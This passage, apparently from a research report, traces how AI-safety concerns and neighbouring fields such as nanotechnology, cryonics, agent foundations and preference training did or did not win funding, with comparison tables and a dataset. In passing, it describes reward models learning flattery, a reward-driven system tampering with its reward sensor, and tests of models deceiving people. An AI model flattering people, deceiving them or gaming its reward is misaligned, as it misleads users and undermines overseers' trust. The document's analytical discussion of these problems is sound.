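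The people involved knew one another well, so Longview's staff did not need a career website to learn about the report. Will MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and is one of Forethought's leaders. Hadshar helped write the report and then wrote the longer career profile, for which she thanks Karnofsky among others. Freitas-Groff, who ran Longview's calls on digital minds, gave a testimonial for Forethought's fundraising page that highlighted the group's influence on how laboratories think about coups.

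A listing can still reach people outside that circle. 80,000 Hours tagged 11 podcast episodes with the topic between October 2025 and July 2026, though it applied the tag loosely, for example to an interview with Yoshua Bengio about building safe superintelligence. The deadline for Longview's call came fourteen months after the first profile, which gave some readers enough time to learn about the subject and prepare an application. In *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, a Longview programme officer asked readers to pass the call on to anyone who should work on the problem, and readers who already knew the subject would have been better able to do so.

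But 80,000 Hours wrote that there were few jobs in the area and that badly executed plans could backfire, so most people should bear the risk in mind and only those well placed to help should work on it directly. This advice makes a large surge of applicants less likely than the problem's high rank would suggest. Comparing applications for relevant jobs and grants before and after April 2025 would be a better test than the order of events.

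The evidence so far suggests that the listing mostly recorded a judgement a small network had already made, then spread it to people who might later need grants. The Coefficient employee who offered career funding hoped ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027, but expected "rough going for the first 50".

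## Concerns that stalled, faded or were absorbed

It is too early to know whether the concern about AI-enabled coups will become a lasting field. Molecular nanotechnology is easier to judge after 40 years. By the late 1980s it had a popular book, a dedicated institute and a famous advocate, yet it never attracted much money. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, had an institutional home for about ten years and then lost it. Training AI on human preferences proved so useful to companies that it no longer needed advocates. In November 2022, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX cut off funding for people whose field was otherwise growing.

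### Factories that build with molecules

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", microscopic machines that would bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern. He later worked out a more limited proposal, atomically precise manufacturing, in which a desktop factory would build objects from a data file, as a 3D printer does. Tiny motors and gears would carry each molecule to the exact place where it should react, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules drift around in a solution until they meet.

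Drexler calculated that such factories could double in number in less than 10,000 seconds, or about three hours, so one factory could become more than 250 within a day. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) warns that a government or a terrorist group could cheaply mass-produce weapons, including new kinds of drone, and that centrifuges for enriching uranium might become much easier to make. The best-known fear was "grey goo", tiny machines that use up the Earth's resources to copy themselves. Drexler thought this could happen only if someone designed the machines to do it, and that other dangers would come first.

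Scientists did not agree that any of this was possible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not think they could reliably predict what real factories would do. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued against Drexler in print.

### Publicity before science

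Cryonics had a similar history. Its practitioners preserve people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer keep them alive, hoping that future doctors will revive them. Robert Ettinger made the case in a 1964 book, *The Prospect of Immortality*, but half a century later organizations such as Alcor had preserved only about 250 people.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) asked why cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had grown so slowly. He was looking for lessons for Open Philanthropy's AI programme, and he chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in 2016. In both fields, advocates wrote for the public before they had done much technical work. Both attracted media attention, which irritated chemists and cryobiologists, who felt their own research deserved it more. Some also wrongly suspected that the publicity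 had brought in large sums.

Cryonics advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively about cryobiologists, their most natural recruits. The cryobiologists then tried to keep them out. By one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists kept calling cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the rules of their professional societies to block new cryonicist members. Cryonicists had to build their own storage vessels after cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only suitable supplier.

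Nanotechnology's advocates lost funding as well as goodwill. Drexler had made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, which had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, largely excluded him and supported chemistry and materials science with nearer-term uses. The Foresight Institute, which promoted his ideas, had revenue of $814,135 in 2013.

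Muehlhauser stresses that he is very unsure whether the quarrels made much difference, since doubts about whether the technologies could work might alone explain the slow growth. The order of Drexler's books fits Muehlhauser's explanation, because the detailed technical one, *Nanosystems*, came six years after the popular one. But a working prototype would probably have won over some hostile chemists, and nobody had one. The quarrels most likely mattered by making it harder to find out whether Drexler was right, since the people best able to check were reluctant to associate with him.

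### Two decisions by the same funder

Open Philanthropy considered nanotechnology and AI at the same time, so the two are unusually easy to compare. Its March 2015 ranking of global risks put AI in the second of five tiers and atomically precise manufacturing in the fourth, which it did not plan to pursue. A lack of personal contact does not explain the difference, because Nick Beckstead, who prepared the nanotechnology review, had worked with Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute.

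The review gives several reasons for caution. Policy research would be premature without agreement on whether the technology was feasible. The people the foundation interviewed thought that anyone watching closely would see dangerous progress coming, so little would be lost by waiting. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making the technology safer, and could suggest only that designers limit factories to a range of products that excluded weapons. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had each published a safety research agenda for AI.

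The foundation was also unsure whether it wanted the technology to arrive sooner. The physicist Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, but that money would have helped create the danger as well as the benefits. This was less of a problem for AI in 2015, because companies and universities were already developing it and a donor could fund safety research alone.

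The other difference between AI and nanotechnology was expert support. Open Philanthropy was impressed that many experts had signed the Puerto Rico open letter on AI, and nanotechnology had no such letter. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Open Philanthropy said that Daniel Dewey would work on AI full-time and that Beckstead would also spend a significant share of his time on it.

The nanotechnology review was brief. It relied mainly on conversations with five people and did not try to settle the technical dispute. Still, nothing since suggests a missed opportunity. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a technology at an early stage, with no unified discipline and a literature still dominated by old speculative papers.

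80,000 Hours added nanotechnology to its career advice 36 years after Drexler's book. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Hilton (2022) rated the problem "potentially top depending on fit". He based the profile largely on Open Philanthropy's review and a later post on nanotechnology strategy, so it included the funder's doubts. 80,000 Hours warned that it might be too early to achieve anything, that signs such as new companies would probably give people time to act, and that clumsy early efforts might put others off. No large funder took up the problem afterwards.

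### Agent foundations

A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but a powerful AI system would be part of the world it reasoned about. It would also be much smaller than that world and might be able to rewrite its own code. Standard theories of rational choice mostly ignore these complications. "Embedded Agency" (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, set out the resulting puzzles and became the usual introduction to agent foundations.

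One puzzle is how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that have not been proved. In standard probability theory, a reasoner who accepts the rules of arithmetic must be certain of everything that follows from them, including digits of pi that nobody has computed. But a reasoner who has not calculated a digit should give each possible value a chance of about one in ten. In 2016 MIRI researchers proposed a solution, logical induction, which treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that a reasoner can hold sensible beliefs about mathematics before finding a proof.

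Researchers hoped such results would eventually let engineers predict how an AI system would behave after it had learned a great deal or modified itself, since tests cannot cover those situations in advance.

MIRI made agent foundations research its focus in 2013, but moved its main effort in 2017 to a programme with more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, said the newer programme had "largely failed". Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale, but large language models were giving other safety researchers something to experiment on. A team could test whether a model deceived people and publish the result within months. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals asked specifically for projects on deep learning. Theorists studying idealised reasoners could not offer funders results so quickly, or show them a model behaving better.

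### MIRI turns to politics

In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) placed policy and public communication above research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, or at least to build the legal and technical means to stop it later, which it compared to an off switch.

GPT-4 and its predecessor impressed MIRI's staff more than some of them expected, which made them more pessimistic about solving alignment in time. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected human-level AI within nine years. The public was also more receptive than the staff expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read web page for a week, and a US Senate forum on AI opened with a question to its guests about how likely they thought doom was.

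One staff member dissented in a note to the update, arguing that MIRI was best at research and that technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies would achieve more than public campaigning. The leadership went ahead, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls public communication and policy change its "new top priority". The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time.

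MIRI dropped its oldest research field because its leaders had become more worried about AI. One reader objected that the point of an AI pause is to make time for such research, so somebody should be doing it. MIRI granted in a reply under the newsletter that the team's work was worth having, but its leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves.

The field had a well-known text and a ten-year record, but it had depended on one employer, and its researchers did not quickly find new support. Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) reports that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet secured funding. A new group, AFFINE, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received only fairly small amounts.

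### A new home in 2026

Agent foundations has since partially recovered. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* on the launch of Sequent, a nonprofit started by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that studies alignment theory. Sequent soon renamed itself Resolution and received the $160 million grant missing from Coefficient's public database. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came only six weeks after the first conversation.

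Progress in AI, which had helped push theory out of favour, now helped revive it. Resolution argued that AI models had become good enough at mathematics to speed up theoretical research, and cited the recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. It also argued that theory suits automation because researchers can check a machine's work better with a proof than with an experiment alone.

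Five researchers, including Demski and Garrabrant, then formed an agent foundations team at Resolution. They plan to continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team, with projects on how minds form concepts, when agents should trust each other, and the basis of game theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that he generally gives higher priority to delaying it. He had also worried that Resolution's automation might help companies build stronger AI.

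Resolution does not say how much the team will get. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, so splitting the $108 million equally per person would give five people roughly $7 million to $14 million. This estimate is rough because some of the grant will pay for computing and for grants to other groups. The team again has a single employer, the arrangement that failed in 2024, and that employer so far has a single funder.

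### How preference training became ordinary engineering

Bostrom's paperclip story illustrates how hard it is to write down a goal without leaving something out. Safety researchers tried to avoid the problem by having AI learn from people's judgements. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that needed no written definition of success. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking, about 900 times, which looked more like a backflip.

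The method, which researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score *r* that fits their choices. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. In the second stage, the original AI system learns to produce outputs that score well. People need to judge only a small sample, because the reward model scores the rest.

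Companies soon had their own reasons to train language models on human feedback. A model trained only on internet text continues the passage it is given, which is often not what the user wants. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of a GPT-3 model with more than 100 times as many weights. ChatGPT, launched that November, used the same approach.

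By one keyword count, papers on preference training rose from 25 in 2021 to 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025. This 71-fold increase was far larger than the increase for AI safety as a whole. The count covers a family of techniques, including newer methods that skip the separate reward model. Most researchers in this area had no need to care about losing control of AI, since employers would pay them anyway to make a chatbot more helpful.

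Companies adopted preference training without solving the problem that had inspired it, which was how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. A reward model learns what people approve of, which can include flattery and confident mistakes, and people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand. Preference training may have made the problem more pressing, because it made chatbots worth selling and so attracted money for building stronger ones.

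The unsolved part still needs its own funding. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, helped develop RLHF early on at OpenAI and DeepMind, which Resolution calls "today's primary alignment technique". He now wants to develop other methods, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides which is right. The hope is that the judge can spot a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out, even in work too difficult for the judge to check alone.

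### What happened when FTX collapsed

For most of 2022, AI safety seemed to have gained a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund opened to the public in late February with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Beckstead, who wrote the nanotechnology review, ran it. The fund aimed to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. It also experimented with giving other people budgets to make their own grants.

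By 1 September the Future Fund's staff had committed over $160 million, and outside grantmakers another $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). One tally lists $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety between February and August, and estimates the fund's total for AI safety at about $32 million, allowing for grants without a named recipient. The $160 million is not directly comparable with either figure, because it covers investments as well as grants, and every cause the fund supported.

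FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Some people had been promised grants they had not received. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, citing Reuters, describes a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science who had to drop out of Cambridge when his grant never came.

Grantees who had already received FTX money did not know whether they could safely spend it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate demand the return of some payments made in the 90 days before it filed, or earlier if there was fraud. Grantees also had to decide whether they should keep the money, since FTX's customers had lost their savings.

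Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) could afford to return its FTX grant. *Funding from FTX*, published by ARC, explains that most of the money was unspent and other supporters were willing to fill the gap, and that the choice was harder for groups with neither advantage. By 2024 ARC had returned the grant, less legal and administrative costs. The loss did not stop its evaluations team from testing GPT-4 a few months after FTX collapsed.

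Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruist groups, reached a settlement with the FTX estate. A commenter on *Habryka's Quick takes* put FTX's gifts to the charity at roughly $22 million. Another cited a statement in the court filing that suing many small recipients of money passed on by Effective Ventures would have cost more than it was worth. This may have reassured those recipients.

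Redwood Research had received $6.6 million from FTX, over a third of the named AI safety total. It also had years of support from Open Philanthropy, which still funds it. FTX's collapse seems to have ended individual careers and projects, but no whole concern. It also showed that a second independent funder is a weak marker, because the Future Fund would have met that test easily, but for less than nine months.

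### Which tipping events each case had

The last column of the table covers AI safety as a whole, since the Future Fund supported many concerns within it.

| Tipping event | Nanotechnology | Cryonics | Agent foundations | Preference training | AI safety with FTX money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark text | *Engines of Creation* | *The Prospect of Immortality* | "Embedded Agency" | The 2017 backflip paper | *Superintelligence* |
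| Dedicated organisation | Foresight Institute | Alcor | MIRI until 2024, now a team at Resolution | None | Many |
| Champion | None | None | None until 2026 | Company managers | Beckstead, until November 2022 |
| Frontier laboratory hiring | No | No | Not as a programme | Yes | Yes |
| Career listing | Yes, in 2022 | No | Only as part of AI safety | Only as part of AI safety | Yes |
| Triggering event | None | None | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, 19 days after the bankruptcy |

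Some of these entries are debatable. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite having doubts about MIRI's research, so nobody there counts as a champion for agent foundations. Preference training needed no champion at a foundation once it improved a product.

ChatGPT appears in three columns, with a different effect in each. It made preference training standard in the industry. Its release, weeks after AI safety lost a major donor, brought governments into the field. The public alarm that followed helped persuade MIRI to spend its money on politics instead of agent foundations.

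## What the cases share and where they differ

An event such as ChatGPT's launch can help one concern and hurt another, so it makes sense to list all the concerns side by side, with dates.

### Twelve concerns compared

The last two columns give the year total funding passed $10 million and the delay between the landmark text and that point. A dash means there is no clear example on record. "Part of AI safety" means 80,000 Hours has listed only the wider field.

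| Concern | Landmark text | Organisation | Champion | Laboratory hiring | Career listing | Triggering event | $10M passed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2014 | 2000 | 2015 | By 2017 | 2016 | – | 2015 | 6 months |
| Algorithmic bias | 2016 | 2017 | – | By 2018 | – | 2016 | 2017 | 8 months |
| Chatbot harm | – | 2026 | – | – | – | 2024 | 2026 | – |
| Interpretability | 2020 | 2024 | – | By 2020 | Part of AI safety | – | 2024 | 4 years |
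| Dangerous-capability tests | – | 2022 | 2023 | By 2025 | Part of AI safety | 2022 | 2023 | – |
| Cooperative AI | 2020 | 2021 | 2021 | By 2020 | – | – | 2021 | 5 months |
| AI welfare | 2024 | 2022 | 2025 | 2024 | 2024 | 2022 | By 2026 (estimate) | Up to 2 years |
| AI-enabled coups | 2025 | By 2025 | 2026 | – | 2025 | – | Probably by 2026 | Under 2 years |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 1986 | 1980s | – | – | 2022 | – | Never a funded field | 40 years so far |
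| Cryonics | 1964 | 1970s | – | – | – | – | Never a funded field | 62 years so far |
| Agent foundations | 2018 | 2013 | 2026 | – | Part of AI safety | 2022 | Unclear | Up to 8 years |
| Preference training | 2017 | – | Inside companies | By 2017 | Part of AI safety | 2022 | Unknown, company money | – |

The first seven concerns are now funded fields, and AI-enabled coups are a borderline case. Nanotechnology and cryonics stalled, agent foundations lost its home for two years, and companies took over preference training.

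Some entries depend on judgement. ProPublica's investigation "Machine Bias" counts as both a text and a triggering event. Dangerous-capability tests have no agreed text, but if OpenAI's published account of the GPT-4 test counts, the delay was three months. Agent foundations may have passed $10 million years ago, but MIRI spent money on several kinds of research without a public breakdown. Even nanotechnology may have passed $10 million over time, because the Foresight Institute would take in that much about every 12 years at its 2013 income of about $814,000 a year. But nanotechnology never had the recurring grants and several employers that make a field.

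### Why the delays look short

Three of the four well-documented delays are under nine months. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced Musk's gift on 22 January, about six months after Bostrom's book came out. An advocate might conclude that a good book brings in money within a year.

The problem is that people identify landmark texts in hindsight, by whether funders responded to them. Bostrom's book counts as the landmark because funders reacted to it, though they had ignored earlier writing with much the same argument. Campos and Schiff recount that the Singularity Institute first tried to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and turned to its dangers in 2005, which would make the delay before funding ten years. Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper on biased software came 21 years before the ethics fund. Putnam's essay on robots' civil rights is more than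 60 years old.

The delay therefore measures how quickly funders acted once somebody had written a version of the concern that they liked. For cooperative AI, it measures how long a donor who was probably already interested took to announce a foundation. The delay for interpretability was long, at four years, partly because laboratories were paying for the work, so researchers could wait for grants.

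### Necessary and sufficient conditions

An event is necessary for funding if no concern gets funded without it, and sufficient if every concern that has it gets funded. A single funded concern without a landmark text therefore shows that such texts are not necessary, and a single unfunded concern with one shows that they are not sufficient.

Proving that an event *is* necessary would take far more than seven cases. Suppose that only 65% of all funded concerns ever had a dedicated organisation. Seven concerns picked at random would still all have one about 5% of the time, since 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05. An event could therefore occur in all seven cases and still be absent from many others.

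| Event | Funded concerns with it, out of 7 | With it clearly before $10M | Stalled, faded or absorbed concerns with it, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark text | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Dedicated organisation | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Champion | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Laboratory hiring | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Career listing of its own | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triggering event | 4 | 4 | 2 |

No event passes both tests. Only organisations appear in every funded case, and in most of those cases the organisation appeared at the same time as the funding or after it.

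### Texts and organisations

Landmark texts were slightly more common among the concerns that went wrong, and Drexler's and Ettinger's books reached a much larger public than "Zoom In" did. A good text on its own is therefore little reason to expect funding. These cases don't show that a famous book hurts a concern, because a failed concern that nobody wrote a book about would probably not be in the table.

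A dedicated organisation can last for decades without much money, as the Foresight Institute and the early Singularity Institute did. In other cases a funder paid for the organisation from the start, and founding it was one of the things the money made possible. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its $15 million became public on the same day, and Common Sense Media already had a year's budget for its youth institute when it opened. AI Now opened ten months after the first large fund for AI ethics.

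The early institutes also kept people employed on a problem until a funder took an interest. Karnofsky could return to AI risk in 2014 because people had spent more than a decade working on it. Similarly, the agent foundations researchers were out of work when MIRI ended the programme, but they were still available when Resolution wanted a team.

### Champions

The cases differ more in their champions than in their texts. Nobody with a large budget argued for nanotechnology or cryonics, and Beckstead, who reviewed nanotechnology for Open Philanthropy, recommended caution. Agent foundations had no champion until 2026, and then the grant to Resolution took six weeks. The table has a dash for algorithmic bias, chatbot harm and interpretability because no public account names one person who persuaded the funder, though such people may well have existed.

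Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy designed its process to "put major weight on the views of individual leaders and program officers". A foundation that required a committee to agree might have waited years longer to fund an argument it considered speculative.

Somebody with authority has to approve every foundation grant, so calling that person a champion afterwards explains nothing. The idea of a champion is useful only if the person's view was visible before the grant, and sometimes it was. Hogarth warned of "God-like AI" in a newspaper two months before he took over Britain's taskforce. Althaus called the prevention of extreme suffering a neglected priority five years before the Center on Emerging Risk Research, which he helped to start, funded the Cooperative AI Foundation.

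Support without authority is not enough. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore digital minds in 2024, but Good Ventures declined to pay.

Karnofsky became a champion of the loss-of-control concern as a result of earlier events, and his support then led to larger grants. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* credits the Future of Life Institute with partly winning him over. He made his case for treating AI as a major priority in 2016, after Musk's gift had already taken the field past $10 million.

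### Laboratories and career lists

Laboratories hired people to work on interpretability, cooperative AI and AI welfare before each field had received $10 million in grants. For algorithmic bias, and probably for loss of control, the hiring came afterwards. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including one for interpretability under Olah, one for model welfare under Fish and a "frontier red team", which looks for dangerous capabilities. None of the 13 is devoted to cooperation between AI systems or to AI-enabled coups, so a concern can attract outside money without having its own team at Anthropic.

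A laboratory's interest in a concern is also weaker independent confirmation than it looks, because advocates and company founders have known each other from the beginning. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. When laboratories hired people to work on alignment, they hired partly from a circle that had helped them start.

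A concern can also stop being a charitable cause when companies hire people to work on it. Donors had little reason to fund preference training once companies had commercial reasons to pay for it.

Career listings have the weakest record of attracting funding. The listing for loss of control appeared after the funding did, and the one for nanotechnology brought in no funding. Two funded concerns never had a separate listing because 80,000 Hours treated them as part of AI safety, and three others developed without any known listing. Listings may matter later, once a field has more jobs than qualified applicants.

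### Triggering events

Algorithmic bias, chatbot harm and dangerous-capability tests all had a triggering event before their first $10 million in funding. Their early money came mostly from technology donors, companies and governments, few of which had followed the subject for years. Loss of control, interpretability and cooperative AI had no such event. Their first backers were laboratories and private donors, many of whom already took long-term AI risk seriously.

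In AI welfare, the shock came before funders and researchers were ready to respond. Lemoine's claim that Google's chatbot was sentient made news worldwide in 2022, but no funder had a programme for the subject and few researchers could have used the money. The first large gift came nearly two years later, from donors who had their own reasons for giving.

The most likely explanation is that a shock quickly convinces funders who have never thought about a problem and would otherwise take years to persuade, but adds little for those who have already considered it. Seven cases can suggest this pattern but not establish it, especially since sorting them in enough ways will turn up a neat division somewhere.

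### Something to spend the money on

A funder needs work to pay for, a condition that is missing from the six events but fits the cases better than most of them. In the 2016 argument published by Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that he had long considered AI risk important and neglected, and that his biggest doubt had been whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Conversations about open technical problems changed his mind. One such problem was how to keep a system that learns from rewards from tampering with the sensor that reports them, which would earn it the maximum reward without doing the task.

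Each funded concern came with work that other people could take up. Dafoe and his colleagues offered a list of problems, Olah offered circuits for beginners to take apart, and ARC Evals had run a test that others could repeat. When Drexler was asked how to make nanotechnology safer, he had no research agenda to suggest. Agent foundations did have an agenda, but its researchers could not show quick results, so having an agenda is not enough on its own.

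### A dataset of 323 events

The keyword counts for interpretability and preference training, and the grant tallies for governance and evaluations, come from a dataset published in July 2026. It lists 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 actors and 18 areas such as interpretability and governance. Each row records one dated fact, with a source and the compiler's level of confidence. Paper counts for 23 areas come from separate keyword searches.

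The compiler's main conclusion is that money and research attention rarely arrive together. For each direction, the dataset compares the actual number of papers with the number its grants would predict:

gap = papers ÷ (average papers per grant dollar across the field × the direction's grant dollars)

A result above 1 means research is ahead of funding. Interpretability scores 37 on this formula, while governance, agent foundations and the supervision of systems more capable than people all score below 1. These scores are only as accurate as the grant records, as the missing interpretability grants showed. Adding any missing governance grants would put funding even further ahead of research in that field. Agent foundations probably scores low partly because the work is older than its name, so a keyword search misses early papers.

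These corrections affect the numbers more than the general conclusion. Cooperative AI received funding within months of its founding paper, but interpretability received it only after years of papers. Research attention therefore does not reliably cause funding or result from it.

The dataset also shows that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Its itemised grants total $764 million, of which philanthropists gave about $415 million and governments about $339 million. Nearly all the government money dates from 2023 or later, so governments account for about 59% of the $577 million recorded from 2022 onwards. In 2023, Britain's £100 million (about $125 million) exceeded the combined $88 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

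Governments' lead in announced money probably did not last. Coefficient, the largest private funder, counted $351 million for AI safety in 2025, more than the dataset records for all governments in all years combined. The dataset has no annual total for Coefficient after 2024, and it counts several government budgets in full although officials will spend them over four or five years.

The dataset's main flaw, which the compiler acknowledges, is that the number of events depends on how hard someone searched for them. Excluding payments, it has five events for 2005 to 2012 and 82 for 2024 to mid-2026. The field did grow, but the compiler also searched recent years much more thoroughly. Failures are especially easy to miss. The dataset records only three closures, all famous: the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's Superalignment team and the FTX Future Fund. A two-person project that quietly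 ran out of money would leave nothing to find, so the dataset cannot show what share of new concerns succeed.

### How bioethics took over from doctors

Fields outside AI can help show whether these patterns belong only to one community. Muehlhauser's 2017 survey, which covered nanotechnology and cryonics, also looked at how several other fields had grown. He found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. But the fields differed enormously in who paid, how actively funders directed the work, and how much growth came from outside events.

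He studied the case of bioethics most closely. Until the 1960s, American doctors decided for themselves what was ethical in medicine. Then heart transplants raised new questions, and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades, made the old arrangement look inadequate. Most of the medical profession saw these questions as a distraction from treating patients. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics.

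Theologians and philosophers took up the questions instead, and foundations paid many of them to do it full-time. Rockefeller money helped start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years, the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had already done the work. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course in the subject.

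Muehlhauser estimates that all this cost $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, worth several times as much in today's money. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without that money, but he also thinks the funders were lucky. His account rests on a few published histories, some of which he only skimmed.

European doctors had the same transplants and dilemmas, but their professional bodies never gave up authority over medical ethics, according to Robert Baker's history, which Muehlhauser quotes. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and European bioethicists remained secondary figures. So new technology did not create an influential profession of bioethicists where an established group was already dealing with the problem.

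The same condition helps explain the AI cases. No academic field was responsible for studying the risk of losing control of AI, and no public body was testing models for dangerous capabilities before 2023. Nanotechnology's advocates, by contrast, had to deal with chemists who already had the laboratories and the government's attention. A vacant subject is not enough to get a concern funded, since AI welfare was vacant for decades, but it means newcomers do not have to take authority from anybody.

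In bioethics, funding came before the landmark texts. The Kennedy Institute's early hires wrote the Belmont Report of 1978 and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, two of the most influential works in the field. A funder who waited for a landmark text before supporting the field would have withheld money that helped produce one.

### Other ways to grow a field

Some of Muehlhauser's shorter cases show that a movement can grow without a few large donors. American environmentalism grew largely through small donations and local groups. The share of Americans who wanted the government to give more attention to air and water pollution rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Foundations paid for only a tiny part of the first Earth Day. Campos and Schiff contrast such movements with AI risk, which a small elite has led and advocates long presented as a technical problem with little public appeal. The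 chatbot lawsuits are the closest AI equivalent, since parents took part and legislators responded.

Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, began as an organised project with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938. Its supporters had a detailed programme ready when high inflation and unemployment discredited its rivals in the 1970s, which broadly fits Kingdon's idea of policy windows. But Muehlhauser suspects that neoliberalism succeeded mainly because its policies benefited rich people and large companies, which could pay to promote them. Preference training had a similar advantage on a smaller scale because companies could sell the result, whereas nobody expected to profit from agent foundations.

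Law and economics, which analyses legal rules with economic tools, benefited from easy early discoveries. One scholar recalled that an article could go from idea to acceptance by a leading journal in four days. The Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at elite law schools, and other schools felt pressure to keep up. Interpretability also offered beginners quick results, and in both fields such results made it easier for funders to see what they were getting for their money.

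### Frickel and Gross's theory

Sociologists have tried to state in general terms what new fields need. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compared successful and failed attempts to change how scholars think. They defined such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars, and proposed four conditions:

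- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status thinkers are unhappy with the main ideas of the day.
- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as research money, jobs, equipment and prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members have places to meet and recruit people, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments.
- Its success depends on presenting its ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people already in the field.

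The condition about high-status critics does not explain how these concerns began. Yudkowsky was a self-taught writer when he co-founded the Singularity Institute. Cooperative AI had well-placed founders, but they were extending game theory rather than criticizing it. Status mattered later, when Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the fear of losing control of AI respectable.

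If success is measured by funding, successful concerns had resources almost by definition. Resources other than money are a fairer test of whether resources matter, and they helped in several cases. Interpretability researchers had access to large models through their employers, and ProPublica gave fairness researchers a public dataset. But resources did not guarantee success. Agent foundations researchers had salaries and an office at MIRI for about ten years, and the field still faded.

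Recruitment distinguishes the cases better. The Puerto Rico conference and later training programmes gave AI safety regular contact with newcomers, whereas cryobiologists changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists out. People don't have to meet through academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside universities, much of it around the blog LessWrong.

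Presentation is the condition that best fits the cases. Civil-rights funders recognised biased software as discrimination, and the phrase "AI-enabled power grabs" described problems that engineers and lawyers could work on. Cryonics advocates, by contrast, insulted the scientists they needed. The condition's weakness is that good presentation is much easier to recognise once it has worked.

The theory's definition also fits these cases awkwardly. Researchers mostly ignored concerns about losing control of AI rather than resisting them, and few people opposed cooperative AI. The concerns that stalled, nanotechnology and cryonics, were the ones that met the strongest organised resistance from neighbouring scientists. Frickel and Gross's conditions may describe how to win a dispute within a discipline better than how to create a field where no one is working yet.

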